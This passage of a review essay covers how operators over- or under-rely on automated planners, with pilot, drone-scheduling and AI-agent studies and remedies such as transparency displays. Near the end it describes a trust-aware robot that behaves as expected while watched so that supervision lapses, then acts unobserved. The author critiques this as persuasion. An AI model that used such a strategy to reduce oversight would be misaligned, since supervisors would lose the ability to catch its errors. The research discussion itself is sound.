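- In the sketching version, pilots drew a route leg by leg on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- In the limits version, pilots could also set the most turbulence and rain they would accept, and the computer found the shortest route within those limits.
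- In the automatic version, the computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem, on the assumption that the pilot wanted no turbulence and no rain.

All the pilots thought aloud while working through the same four cases. The researchers chose the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms, because the computer handled it badly. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms, even though the storms could easily have merged and a western route was better.

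| Number of pilots out of 10 | Sketching | Limits | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the same route as the computer | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: chose the more efficient direction | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |

Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The counts were four of ten pilots with that design and one of ten in another group. If the design made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 30% of the time.

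The first case is much stronger evidence that the computer influenced pilots (p < 0.004). All 30 pilots went north of the storm. The computer's route turned south soon after passing it, and 18 of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer chose that route. Six of the ten who drew their own stayed farther from the storm in case the forecast was wrong. Both routes were reasonable, so the case doesn't show that the pilots made a mistake.

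Layton and colleagues attribute the difference to what the pilots looked at. Those who drew a route had to choose each leg, so they zoomed in on the point where the shortest path passed close to the storm and began to wonder whether the storm might move. Most of the others looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country and saw nothing wrong with it.

In the third case, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction instead of simply taking the computer's, more than in either of the other groups. Several drew the western route, ruled it out because of moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end, and went back to the computer's route without examining it as critically. One of these pilots said afterwards that the western route was preferable.

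Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, because it describes the result, a pilot following a planner that was wrong, but not how the pilot reached that decision. The one pilot in the sketching group who chose the eastern route did so without any suggestion, by repeatedly picking the next point on the map that looked clearest and never comparing the two directions as a whole.

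Airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground, seem open to the same influence. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, compared the three versions with 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots. They found that a suggestion early in a person's own assessment could affect how that person understood the situation and judged the alternatives.

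### When the poor plan meets the stated goals

In the limits version, pilots communicated their goals by telling the computer what to avoid. In the San Antonio case, the strictest limits produced the worse route, which was the eastern one. A pilot who asked for no turbulence and no rain got that route because the forecast showed a clear gap there, while a pilot who accepted a little of both got the western route.

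The computer had followed the instruction, but the pilots had no way to ask for a route that would still be safe if the forecast was wrong. In the terms used earlier, the objective function had no q for uncertainty. The limits the pilots had set may even have made the plan more convincing. One pilot in the first case said of the computer's route, "I can get by with the constraints I placed on it", then checked the fuel and flying time and accepted it. The pilot had a standard for judging the plan, as Miller recommends, but stopped checking once the plan met it.

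Removing the computer's suggestions would have caused other errors. In the second case, four of the ten pilots who had to draw their own routes went south into headwinds, so their flights used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the winds. In the San Antonio case, one pilot drew a detour around the entire storm system that used 24% more fuel than the western route. The computer was better at finding efficient routes than at allowing for uncertainty, so a pilot who trusted it equally for both would trust it too little for the first or too much for the second.

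Layton and colleagues recorded what pilots chose but did not measure trust, so their experiment doesn't show whether pilots who chose the eastern route trusted the computer more than the other pilots did.

### An operator who accepted every schedule

Operators can also rely on a planner too much by adding nothing to its work. To find out how well the four vehicles would search without human guidance, Clare ran the test mission mentioned earlier. The operator still identified targets, answered messages and approved attacks, but accepted every schedule without editing it and never created a search task.

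The vehicles covered 56.2% of the area. In the 60 missions of the earlier experiment with adjustable priorities, the average was 61.7%, and in the best group of 11 missions it was 76.6%.

Accepting everything the planner proposed was not the best policy because the vehicles' search method was short-sighted. The vehicles tended to neglect remote, unsearched areas, which operators could correct by creating search tasks there. A schedule with a better score did not necessarily make up for this weakness.

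The test combined two policies, accepting everything and adding nothing, so it doesn't show that operators should have rejected more schedules. The second policy may have caused most of the harm. Compared with operators in the worst group, those in the best group asked for new schedules more often, spent less time examining them, and created more search tasks. They seem to have let the planner schedule quickly while correcting the part of its work they knew was weak.

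The comparison also rests on a single simulated mission, so Clare could not know how much the result varied by chance. If a second run had covered 62%, the average operator would have had no clear advantage over it. The gap between the simulated mission and the best group is even less reliable, because Clare selected that group by coverage, and some of its missions were probably lucky.

A later experiment gives some support. Its 48 participants flew 96 missions and covered 63.0% of the area on average. Coverage was above the 56.2% benchmark in 80 missions and below it in 16. This experiment included many more missions, but the benchmark still comes from the same single run.

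The advantage may also be limited to searching. When Clare ranked the missions by how many targets operators found, the operators' actions did not differ significantly between the best and worst missions.

### Operators who did worse than the planner alone

Some operators would have covered more ground by accepting everything. Clare estimated how fast the vehicles searched new parts of the map, before allowing for the fact that fewer unsearched parts remain as a mission goes on:

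| Missions | Search tasks created every two minutes | Estimated search speed, in map cells per second |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepted everything | 0 | 2.9 |
| Lowest coverage (26 missions) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| All 60 missions | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Highest coverage (11 missions) | 4.4 | 4.9 |

In Clare's model, operators who create fewer than 2.5 search tasks every two minutes slow the search down. This can't fully explain the weakest group's results, because the operator who accepted everything created no search tasks and still did better. The weakest group must have done something that actively held the vehicles back. They may have put their search tasks in poor places. They also asked for new schedules less often than the best group and took longer over each one, which could have left the vehicles following old schedules when better ones were available.

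If slow decisions were the cause, the weakest operators relied on the planner too little for scheduling, even if they relied on it too much for searching. An overall trust rating would not show this difference. But it isn't certain that these operators did worse than the planner would have alone, because the estimate for the planner alone comes from the same single mission.

### Dissatisfied operators intervened more

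Operators who were less satisfied with the planner's schedules created more search tasks. The correlation was moderate (−0.39) and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). That p-value treats the 60 missions as separate observations, but it would still be about 0.03 with a sample size of 30, the number of operators.

Clare uses satisfaction as a proxy for trust and concludes that operators with less trust may intervene more. But intervening more could also have caused the dissatisfaction. When operators put area coverage first, the vehicles ignored the search tasks the operators created, so those who created the most tasks had the most reason to be dissatisfied.

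Either way, this is not evidence of harmful underreliance. Operators in the best group were significantly less satisfied than those in the worst (p = 0.007). Clare's explanation is that they had noticed the planner's faults and adjusted to them. If that is right, an interface that made these operators happier with the schedules without making them less dependent on the planner's short-sighted search could have reduced the area they covered.

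### Operators who ignored the planner's timing

Operators seem to perform worse when they ignore the planner's prompts to consider a new schedule. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested three rates of prompting in a similar simulation with several different unmanned vehicles. Operators could follow the prompts or ask for a new schedule whenever they liked.

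Frequent replanning could cause high workload and eventually worse results. Operators who did not follow the planner's timing tended to perform poorly. Cummings and colleagues conclude that those who ignored its prompts and replanned rapidly on their own increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

A plausible reason for the second effect is that a vehicle wastes the time it spent travelling if it gets a new task before finishing the last one. Vehicles that divide tasks among themselves may also need time to settle on an arrangement, and an operator who keeps asking for changes can interrupt them before they do.

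The finding about timing is a correlation, so it doesn't show which came first. Operators who are already struggling may miss prompts as a result, then request schedule after schedule to catch up. To test whether following the prompts helps, researchers could randomly assign operators either to respond only to prompts or to choose freely.

Operators sometimes have good reason to replan often. In the experiment with adjustable priorities, the best group replanned more often than the worst. The prompts in that experiment appeared when the planner had found a better schedule, so operators who responded quickly usually got an improvement by the planner's own measure. This differs from replanning more often than the planner finds improvements.

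Operators' preferences about timing may depend heavily on the designer's choice of default. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, let operators change how often the planner prompted them. Most did so, but the initial rate had a significant effect on the rates they chose. An operator who keeps a default setting, or changes it only slightly, may therefore be telling the planner less about their own preferences than it appears.

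### Workload and time pressure

High workload can make operators rely on a planner too much or too little. An overloaded operator may accept a schedule without checking it, as Westin's air traffic controllers probably did when they accepted far more advice in busy scenarios than in quiet ones. This is over-reliance if the schedule is poor. Another operator may ignore the planner's flashing prompt to save time, and so miss a schedule that was good.

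In Clare's model, underreliance can reinforce itself. An operator who sees disappointing results trusts the planner less and intervenes more, which adds to the operator's workload. Once the operator is busy more than about 70% of the time, each intervention becomes less effective. The results then get worse, so trust drops further and the operator works even harder.

The 70% threshold comes from earlier research, but the model's other assumption, that operators contribute nothing when they are busy all the time, is a guess. The missions gave little opportunity to test this part of the model because operators were busy, on average, about 60% of the time at the start and 30% by the end.

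Operators can rely too much on a planner even without time pressure. Layton's pilots had about 20 minutes for each case, and those with the automatic version used the time to look at alternatives, but some still chose the poor route. More time helps only if operators spend it examining the part of the plan that is wrong.

### Mistakes that operators can see and mistakes that they can't

People tend to react to how a plan looks, because its quality is harder to judge. In the four-vehicle simulation, the participants who complained about idle vehicles saw what looked like an obvious mistake. It may have been one, but a vehicle can also be idle because it is about to need fuel. A planner that makes small, visible mistakes may lose more trust than one that makes serious mistakes nobody can see, such as treating a forecast as certain.

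Operators can distrust a good plan when they can't see its purpose. In *Technology can cut plane contrails by two-thirds*, Ritchie describes dispatchers who could choose routes designed to avoid contrails, the trails of ice crystals behind aircraft that contribute to global warming. These routes often required planes to climb and descend in mid-flight, which is safe but unusual. The dispatchers saw the routes only from above, on a flat map, so they had trouble seeing why the planes needed to change height. This made them less confident in the plans, and because taking part was voluntary, the standard route was the easy choice.

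These dispatchers were not necessarily all relying on the planner too little. A dispatcher's job is mainly to get flights to their destinations safely, on time and at a reasonable cost. Someone who rejected the unusual route because it added work for no benefit to the airline had different goals from those built into the planner. A dispatcher did rely on the planner too little if they wanted to avoid contrails but rejected the route because it looked strange.

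By contrast, the poor route to San Antonio was clear of rain and turbulence on the forecast map, while the better route had a visible flaw near its end. Pilots who compared the two routes only by that flaw would prefer the poor one.

### Attitudes and gaming experience

Operators' general attitudes also matter, even before they have seen the planner work. Cummings and colleagues found that operators with negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft tended to perform poorly. People who dislike the technology may dismiss its suggestions, but they may also be less motivated to do well in the experiment.

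The evidence on video games seems contradictory at first. In the 2010 experiment, people with gaming experience tended to work more closely with the planner and got better results. In Clare's later experiment, frequent gamers were more inclined to trust the planner too much. Among these gamers, those whom Clare encouraged to start with less trust covered more ground than those encouraged to start with more.

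Both results could be true if gamers are quicker to follow a planner. That would help when the main risk is that operators ignore useful prompts, and hurt when the planner's search needs correcting. If so, the decision to select or avoid gamers as operators should depend on how good the planner is.

### People supervising AI agents

Among recent studies, He and colleagues' 2025 experiment gives the most direct evidence of overreliance on AI agents. Most of that evidence concerns trust, but the task involving a trip to Japan also shows what people did. Even participants who could see and replace the agent's choice of itinerary got a wrong result more than three-quarters of the time. Some may have noticed the problem and failed to fix it, but many must have accepted a mistake that was visible to them.

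This rate is much higher than among Layton's pilots, at most 40% of whom chose the poor route. The pilots had years of experience and could compare several routes on one map. The people supervising the agent lacked that experience and saw only one itinerary at a time. The tasks are too different for the figures to show how much each factor matters.

Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment doesn't show whether people more often accepted faulty plans or rejected good ones, because its averages don't separate the two errors.

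The more reliable an agent is, the longer its operator has to spend checking to catch each mistake. Suppose an agent gets one action in 200 wrong, and its operator takes a minute to check each action and notices half of the mistakes. The operator would spend more than six and a half hours checking for every mistake caught. An operator who stops checking will follow the agent when it is wrong, and whether that is a bad policy depends on how much harm those rare mistakes do. Stopping would be sensible for restaurant bookings, but might not be for payments or missile launches.

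### Who gains from more trust?

More trust is a gain only for operators who trusted the planner too little. Suppose a planner proposes 80 good schedules and 20 bad ones. A cautious operator accepts few of them and a trusting operator accepts most. Both are then allowed to set the planner's priorities, which makes them accept half of the schedules that they would previously have rejected, without making them any better at telling good from bad. To keep the example simple, the schedules stay the same:

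| | Good schedules accepted | Bad schedules accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious operator, before | 40 | 4 | 56 |
| Cautious operator, after | 60 | 12 | 68 |
| Trusting operator, before | 78 | 12 | 86 |
| Trusting operator, after | 79 | 16 | 83 |

The cautious operator makes 12 more correct decisions after stating goals, and the trusting operator makes 3 fewer. In an experiment with equal numbers of both, stating goals would increase trust, acceptance and the average number of correct decisions, even though the trusting operators would do worse.

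The cautious operator's gain also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If rejecting a good schedule does 1 unit of harm and accepting a bad one does 5, the cautious operator's mistakes do 60 units of harm before the change (40 good schedules rejected and 4 bad ones accepted) and 80 afterwards. By this measure the operator's caution was justified, even though they seemed to trust the planner too little.

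Telling the planner their goals can still help operators who already trust it enough. If their priorities turn some of the 20 bad schedules into good ones, they will make fewer mistakes without trusting the planner any more or less. But the planner's remaining mistakes can be harder to notice when it follows their priorities more closely, as the pilots found when the computer gave them a route with no rain and no turbulence.

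## What brings reliance into line with what the planner can do?

Telling a planner one's goals may remove some of its bad plans, but the operator still has to catch the rest. Designers can try preparing operators before the mission, showing them why the planner chose a plan or how confident it is, or having the planner choose plans that operators will understand. Some of these remedies only raise or lower trust in general, without making operators better at telling a good plan from a bad one.

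### Setting expectations before the mission

The easiest remedy is to tell operators what to expect. Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015), in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, report that frequent gamers performed 10% better when the researchers had encouraged them to trust the planner less rather than more. They conclude that influencing trust in this way had "a substantial impact on system performance". The full results, reported in Clare's thesis, are weaker.

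The 48 participants, students and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, each flew two missions in the four-vehicle simulation. After training, 16 of them read six comments from earlier users who liked the planner and found it fast, intuitive and smart. Another 16 read six comments from users who disliked it, and the other 16 read no comments. Psychologists call this kind of preparation priming. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 before the missions and every two minutes during them.

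Clare's model predicted that operators would cover 68.6% of the area after negative comments, 62.7% after none and 60.3% after positive ones. The planner's search was poor, so operators who trusted it less should have corrected it more.

The positive comments raised trust. Before the missions, people who had read them rated their trust 14% higher than those who had read nothing and 21% higher than those who had read negative comments. The negative comments did not lower trust significantly. By the end of the experiment, the three groups gave similar answers to the twelve-statement trust questionnaire, so the effect had worn off within about an hour of use.

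The groups covered almost exactly the same area (p = 0.984). The 10% gain appears only among the 18 participants who played video games at least once a week. Of these, the five who had read negative comments covered 66.0% of the area on average, and the six who had read positive comments covered 59.6%. The p-value for this difference is 0.086, calculated with each person's two missions as separate observations. With 11 people as the observations instead of 22 missions, it could be above 0.2.

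The result is somewhat more believable because the gamers who had read negative comments asked for new schedules more often and created more search tasks, as the best operators had done in the earlier experiment. But Clare decided to analyse gamers separately only after seeing some of the results. Among the 30 non-gamers, the comments affected trust without significantly changing behaviour or coverage. Since the full groups covered the same area, the non-gamers who read negative comments must have covered roughly 3 percentage points less than those who read positive ones.

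The negative comments may also have done harm. In 14 missions, an operator destroyed a friendly target or attacked when orders forbade it, and in 11 of those the operator had read negative comments. Some people may have made mistakes in both of their missions, but even if only eight people were responsible, chance would produce such an uneven split only about 3% of the time. The negative group also took 61% longer than the positive group to answer one chat question and 46% longer to answer another. Clare thinks they had less attention to spare and may have missed the order not to attack, in which case distrusting the scheduler made them worse at a task it didn't handle.

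Both sets of comments were genuine and described the same planner, so they can't both have brought trust closer to what the planner could do. Operators also start from different levels of trust. On a scale from −28 to 44, the five participants with military experience gave the planner an average trust score of 0.8 at the end, compared with 14.3 for the others, although with so few people the difference could be due to chance. A warning that suits a trusting operator could make a wary one trust the planner too little. Operators could do more with a briefing on the planner's specific weakness, which in this case was that it neglected remote parts of the map.

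### A target that discouraged operators

Clare also tried to influence operators' expectations during the mission. A graph showed how much of the area they had covered so far, next to a line that Clare told them was the average of previous users. The line came from the strongest earlier missions for half of the participants, ending at 76.6%, and from the weakest for the other half, ending at 53.2%. Clare expected people with the higher line to be disappointed in the planner, trust it less and intervene more.

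Instead, they came to expect less of the system, and their confidence in their own performance was 30% lower. They did not trust the planner less, intervene more or cover more ground. 79% of them mentioned pressure or frustration in written comments, compared with 13% of those with the lower line. One participant wrote that they "gave up trying to use" the graph.

The operators knew they were behind but not why. A graph of total coverage combines the planner's mistakes with the operator's, so it can't show what either should do differently.

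### Showing the reasons for a plan

If operators can see which factors a planner took into account, they can look for ones it left out. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested this with software that recommended a best plan and a backup for a team of unmanned vehicles. In three of eight missions, the recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent.

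Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of detail. At the lowest level, they saw only the plans. At the next, they also saw the reasons for the recommendation, such as the vehicles' speed and sensor coverage. The highest level added notes on the software's uncertainty, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department, gives the rates at which participants accepted good recommendations and rejected bad ones. The last column combines them, allowing for the fact that five recommendations in eight were good:

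| Information shown | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

People who saw only the plans did little better than the 62.5% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. The reasons helped people accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. The notes on uncertainty also helped them reject bad recommendations but made almost no difference to how often they accepted good ones. Calibration therefore improved. Participants' trust ratings also rose, but their workload and response times did not.

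Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different screen layout. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of several such projects, people again performed best with the most information, but this time took longer to decide. Bhaskara points out that Stowers's team did not report whether the differences in correct acceptances were statistically significant.

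### When more explanation made decisions worse

More information doesn't always help. The 2018 review also describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues, in which participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while software suggested route changes. One group saw only the suggestion, a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it.

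People who saw the reason for a suggestion chose better routes and accepted fewer bad suggestions than those who saw only the suggestion. Adding the age of the report behind the reason removed this benefit. An hour-old report of fog may be out of date, and participants had no obvious way to check, so they seem to have agreed with the software when in doubt.

The group that made the best decisions also reported the least trust. A designer who picked the display with the highest trust ratings would have picked one of the two that led to worse decisions.

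When participants in a second experiment also had information about the alternative route, the reasons helped much less, presumably because people could compare the routes themselves. Among participants given the reasons, those who described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than the others.

Showing information about uncertainty doesn't have a consistent effect on trust either. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found that adding this information to a display did not increase trust any further. Notes about uncertainty should sometimes reduce trust in a plan, so this result isn't a failure.

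More recent experiments mostly support showing operators the reasons for the advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose between two vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, the screen also showed how the calculation used conditions such as weather and terrain, and how those conditions would affect each plan. With this information, participants used the advice more accurately, decided faster, found the task less demanding and trusted the advice more.

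In two earlier experiments by members of the same team, similar displays made people more inclined to agree with the advice in general. Participants got better at telling good advice from bad, but mainly by accepting more of the good advice rather than by rejecting more of the bad. In an experiment by Bhaskara's group, which Tatasciore and colleagues cite, a more detailed display led people to reject bad advice less often and made them worse at telling it from good advice. A detailed explanation can be persuasive in itself, especially if people don't compare it with anything.

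How much an explanation helps also depends on the planner's reliability. Gegoff and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, told participants in advance how reliable the advice would be. When it was less reliable, a more detailed explanation helped them accept good advice and reject bad advice. When it was highly reliable, they still accepted too much of the bad advice, probably because they saw little reason to read explanations of advice that was nearly always right. Detailed explanations may therefore help less with better planners, although those planners also make fewer mistakes for operators to catch.

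### Showing how confident the planner is

A confidence rating takes less time to read than an explanation. It could help operators decide which plans to check, provided the planner is wrong more often when the rating is low.

Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in the same experiment. For 67 participants, each piece of advice had a label describing the software as "somewhat" or "highly" confident, while the other 64 saw no label. Overall, the labels had no effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, and they didn't make the detailed explanations more useful.

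The labels changed how willing people were to agree with the advice but did not make them better at judging it. When the software was only somewhat confident, people rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, and they took longer to decide.

Following confidence labels can backfire, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a planner proposes 100 schedules, and 75 of them are better than the alternative. It labels 50 schedules as high confidence, and 45 of those are better than the alternative. It labels the other 50 as low confidence, and 30 of those are better.

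| What the operator does | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Accepts every schedule | 75 |
| Accepts every high-confidence schedule and rejects the rest | 65 |
| Accepts every high-confidence schedule and checks the rest, judging 80% of them correctly | 85 |

Even the low-confidence schedules are right 60% of the time, so rejecting them all does more harm than good. The rating helps only if the operator uses it to decide which schedules to check and can check them well.

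Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots used a system that helped them deal with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who were shown the system's confidence in each case were less likely to follow bad advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many of them reported rejecting any advice given with low confidence, including advice that was correct. Bartlett and McCarley used a simpler task, where people judged whether a picture contained more blue or orange dots, and found that confidence ratings did not help, whether shown as scores, odds or percentages.

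A planner's confidence rating can also be high for a bad reason. The flight-planning software treated the weather forecast as certain, so it would have given the poor route to San Antonio a high rating.

### Having the planner explain its goals

A planner can explain the objective function behind all of its plans as well as its reasons for a particular one. The planner is then communicating its goals to the operator, instead of the other way around. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that such explanations would be especially useful when a machine is learning what a person wants. People can correct the machine more efficiently if they can see what it has learned so far.

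Bhat and Shi's planner, for example, could misread an operator who rejected a route because of fog. Displaying the estimated weights would let the operator notice and correct the error.

Sanneman and Shah describe two broad ways to explain an objective function. The machine can show the function's quantities and weights, whether all of them, only the most important ones, or a few broader concepts that combine several quantities. It can instead show the behaviour the weights produce, such as its best and worst routes, or what it would do in situations where a wrong choice would have serious consequences.

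They also propose four ways to test whether people have understood:

- People describe in their own words what the machine considers and how much each factor matters.
- They pick the factors from a list and give each one a weight.
- They choose the best of several routes by the machine's standard.
- They produce the route that they think the machine would consider best.

The first two tests measure knowledge of the formula, while the last two measure whether people can use it. Suppose a planner gives the most weight to area coverage, then tracking, then fuel. There are six facts to know, the three quantities and the three comparisons between them. An operator thinks the order is coverage, tracking, then the destruction of hostile targets. The operator has three facts right, and the two lists contain nine different facts, so the score is 3/9, or 0.33.

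The same operator might still draw a good route. If the planner's best route scores 0.80 by its own formula and the operator's scores 0.72, the operator's score on the fourth test is

1 − (0.80 − 0.72) / 0.80 = 0.90

The operator misunderstands one of the planner's goals but can still predict fairly well which schedules it will rank higher, perhaps because fuel rarely matters on this map. Conversely, someone who knows every weight exactly may be unable to work out which of two complicated schedules scores higher.

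Sanneman and Shah propose an experiment to compare these explanations but report no results. They expect weights to work better in simple tasks and demonstrations to work better in complex ones. They also expect people to understand both less well while doing another job at the same time, which would be a problem for an operator supervising four vehicles.

An experiment described in the 2018 review gives some indirect evidence on whether knowing a machine's goals helps people predict what it will do. Participants monitored a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Its display could show its current goal alone, the goal and the main reason for its choices (such as saving time), or both of these plus its predicted arrival time and resource use. Participants anticipated the robot's future state better when they saw its predictions than when they saw only its goal and reason.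 Part of this gain may have come from reading the answers off the screen, but the result suggests that knowing a machine's goals is not enough for people to work out the consequences.

In Tatasciore's experiment, participants could always see how much weight the software gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. The improvement came from also showing how these weights and the conditions led to the recommendation. For a planner with adjustable priorities, the simplest way to do this may be to show how the plan changes when the operator changes a weight. One of Clare's participants wrote that trust increased when the planner "visibly showed how assignments changed according to plan priorities".

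### Choosing plans to suit the operator's trust

All the remedies so far try to change what the operator knows. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023) change the plan instead. Their robot may know a faster route than its supervisor expects, for example because its map is more up to date. A supervisor who sees the robot take an unexpected route may stop it. The robot can avoid this by following the expected route, but that route may take much longer.

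In their model, the supervisor's trust has four levels, with values of 0, 0.26, 0.51 and 0.76. The probability that the supervisor watches the robot is 1 minus the trust value. The expected route raises trust by one level, unless trust is already at the top level. The lowest-cost route lowers trust by one level if the supervisor is watching. Otherwise, the supervisor learns only that the robot reached its goal, and trust rises.

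| Trust | Chance that the supervisor watches | Chance that the cheapest route lowers trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 74% | 74% |
| 0.51 | 49% | 49% |
| 0.76 | 24% | 24% |

The robot therefore does best by taking the routes its supervisor expects while trust is low, and more efficient routes once trust is high. In a simulated Mars mission, this policy had a long-run cost of 179, compared with 416 for a robot that always did what the supervisor expected.

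Zahedi and colleagues then recruited 79 people, mostly students, to supervise a robot for ten rounds. In each round, participants could either watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images. Their map differed from the robot's, so its optimal route looked wrong to them. The adaptive robot took the route participants expected at the two lower levels of trust and the optimal route at the two higher ones.

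In the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 for the adaptive robot, 0.55 for a robot that chose between the two routes at random and 0.39 for one that always took the lowest-cost route. Trust rose even faster with a robot that always took the expected route, but that robot's total cost was 3,170, compared with 156 for the adaptive robot. The size of that gap means little, because it depends on the costs that the researchers assigned to obstacles and because the reported spread of the results doesn't fit the reported statistical test.

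The trust ratings have a problem too. The researchers left out everyone who watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, because those people had seen too little of it. But people who trust a robot watch it less, so this rule probably removed some of the most trusting participants. Judging by the reported statistics, 18 of the 24 people with the adaptive robot remained, but only 10 of the 18 whose robot always took the expected route, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

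### Calibration or persuasion?

Zahedi's adaptive robot does well on calibration if calibration means only that trust matches the robot's ability. The researchers assumed that the robot's map was correct, so a supervisor who trusted the robot completely was right to do so.

But the supervisor has little evidence for that trust. They saw the robot take routes they already agreed with, so they know it can follow a familiar route. They then rely on it to take unfamiliar ones, mostly while they are not watching. Their trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, because it isn't tied to the kind of plan the robot will actually carry out. A robot with a faulty map could earn the same trust by the same method, so in this respect the method is closer to persuasion.

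Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's model may be wrong. To allow for this, they suggest attaching a high penalty to failures that happen when nobody is watching, so that the robot would not always aim for complete trust. This would help if the robot could estimate realistically how often it was wrong, but it wouldn't help with errors the robot had no evidence of.

Supervising less can be worthwhile. In the experiment, a participant who watched the robot earned 100 points if it succeeded, or 50 for stopping it when it went wrong. A participant who labelled images instead earned 200 points if the robot succeeded and lost 200 if it failed. Labelling therefore earned more on average as long as the robot failed in fewer than about 29% of rounds. With an armed aircraft, the acceptable failure rate would be far lower.

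The framework also allows the robot to explain why its map differs from the supervisor's, though this takes time. If the supervisor can check the explanation, they have a reason to accept the unfamiliar route. Researchers could test whether the trust is deserved by putting errors in the robot's map and counting how many supervisors catch with each method.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Operators can also make their own decision before seeing the planner's plan. This gives them something to compare the plan with, and the plan can't influence their first view of the problem.

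The airline pilots who drew their own routes were more likely to question the weather forecast, but some of them chose slower routes. Operators who decide first and then compare their plan with the planner's might avoid both kinds of mistake, but only if they are willing to give up their own plan. The forecasters preferred their own predictions to those of a better model, which suggests that many people would not be willing.

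Time is another obstacle. Operators in the four-vehicle simulation typically asked for a new schedule once or twice a minute, so spending 20 seconds on their own plan each time would take up between a third and two-thirds of the mission. They could instead answer one question before an important decision, such as which vehicle should go to the harbour. If their answer differed from the planner's, they would know which part of the schedule to check.

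### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Calibration | Effort for the operator | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments from earlier users | Positive comments raised trust for a while | Little reading, but perhaps less attention to spare after negative comments | No overall change in coverage, and more wrongful attacks after negative comments |
| Reasons and uncertainty | Usually better, but some displays made people agree too readily | Usually no higher, though decisions were sometimes slower | Usually more correct decisions |
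| Confidence ratings | People relied less on low-confidence advice but judged it no better | Higher when confidence was low | No overall change |
| Explaining the planner's goals | Could help people predict plans, if they can work out what the weights imply | Rises with the number of quantities | Could make it easier to correct the planner |
| Plans suited to the operator's trust | Raised trust in a robot with a correct map, with no test on a faulty one | Less monitoring | Lower total cost |
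| Deciding first | Gives operators a plan to compare with the planner's | High | Pilots noticed more risks but sometimes chose slower routes |

Showing the planner's reasons and uncertainty has the best support, because several experiments separately measured how people responded to good and bad advice. It also requires less work from operators than editing the plan, which did not improve calibration among people using an AI agent. The best displays connected those reasons to something operators could check for themselves, such as a message from a commander.

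General warnings are more useful when operators all make the same mistake, such as accepting schedules without correcting the planner's search.

A planner that accepts stated goals could show how well each plan meets them. This information could reassure operators too much, so the display should also list the assumptions that would make the plan fail if they were wrong, such as the forecast in the pilots' case.
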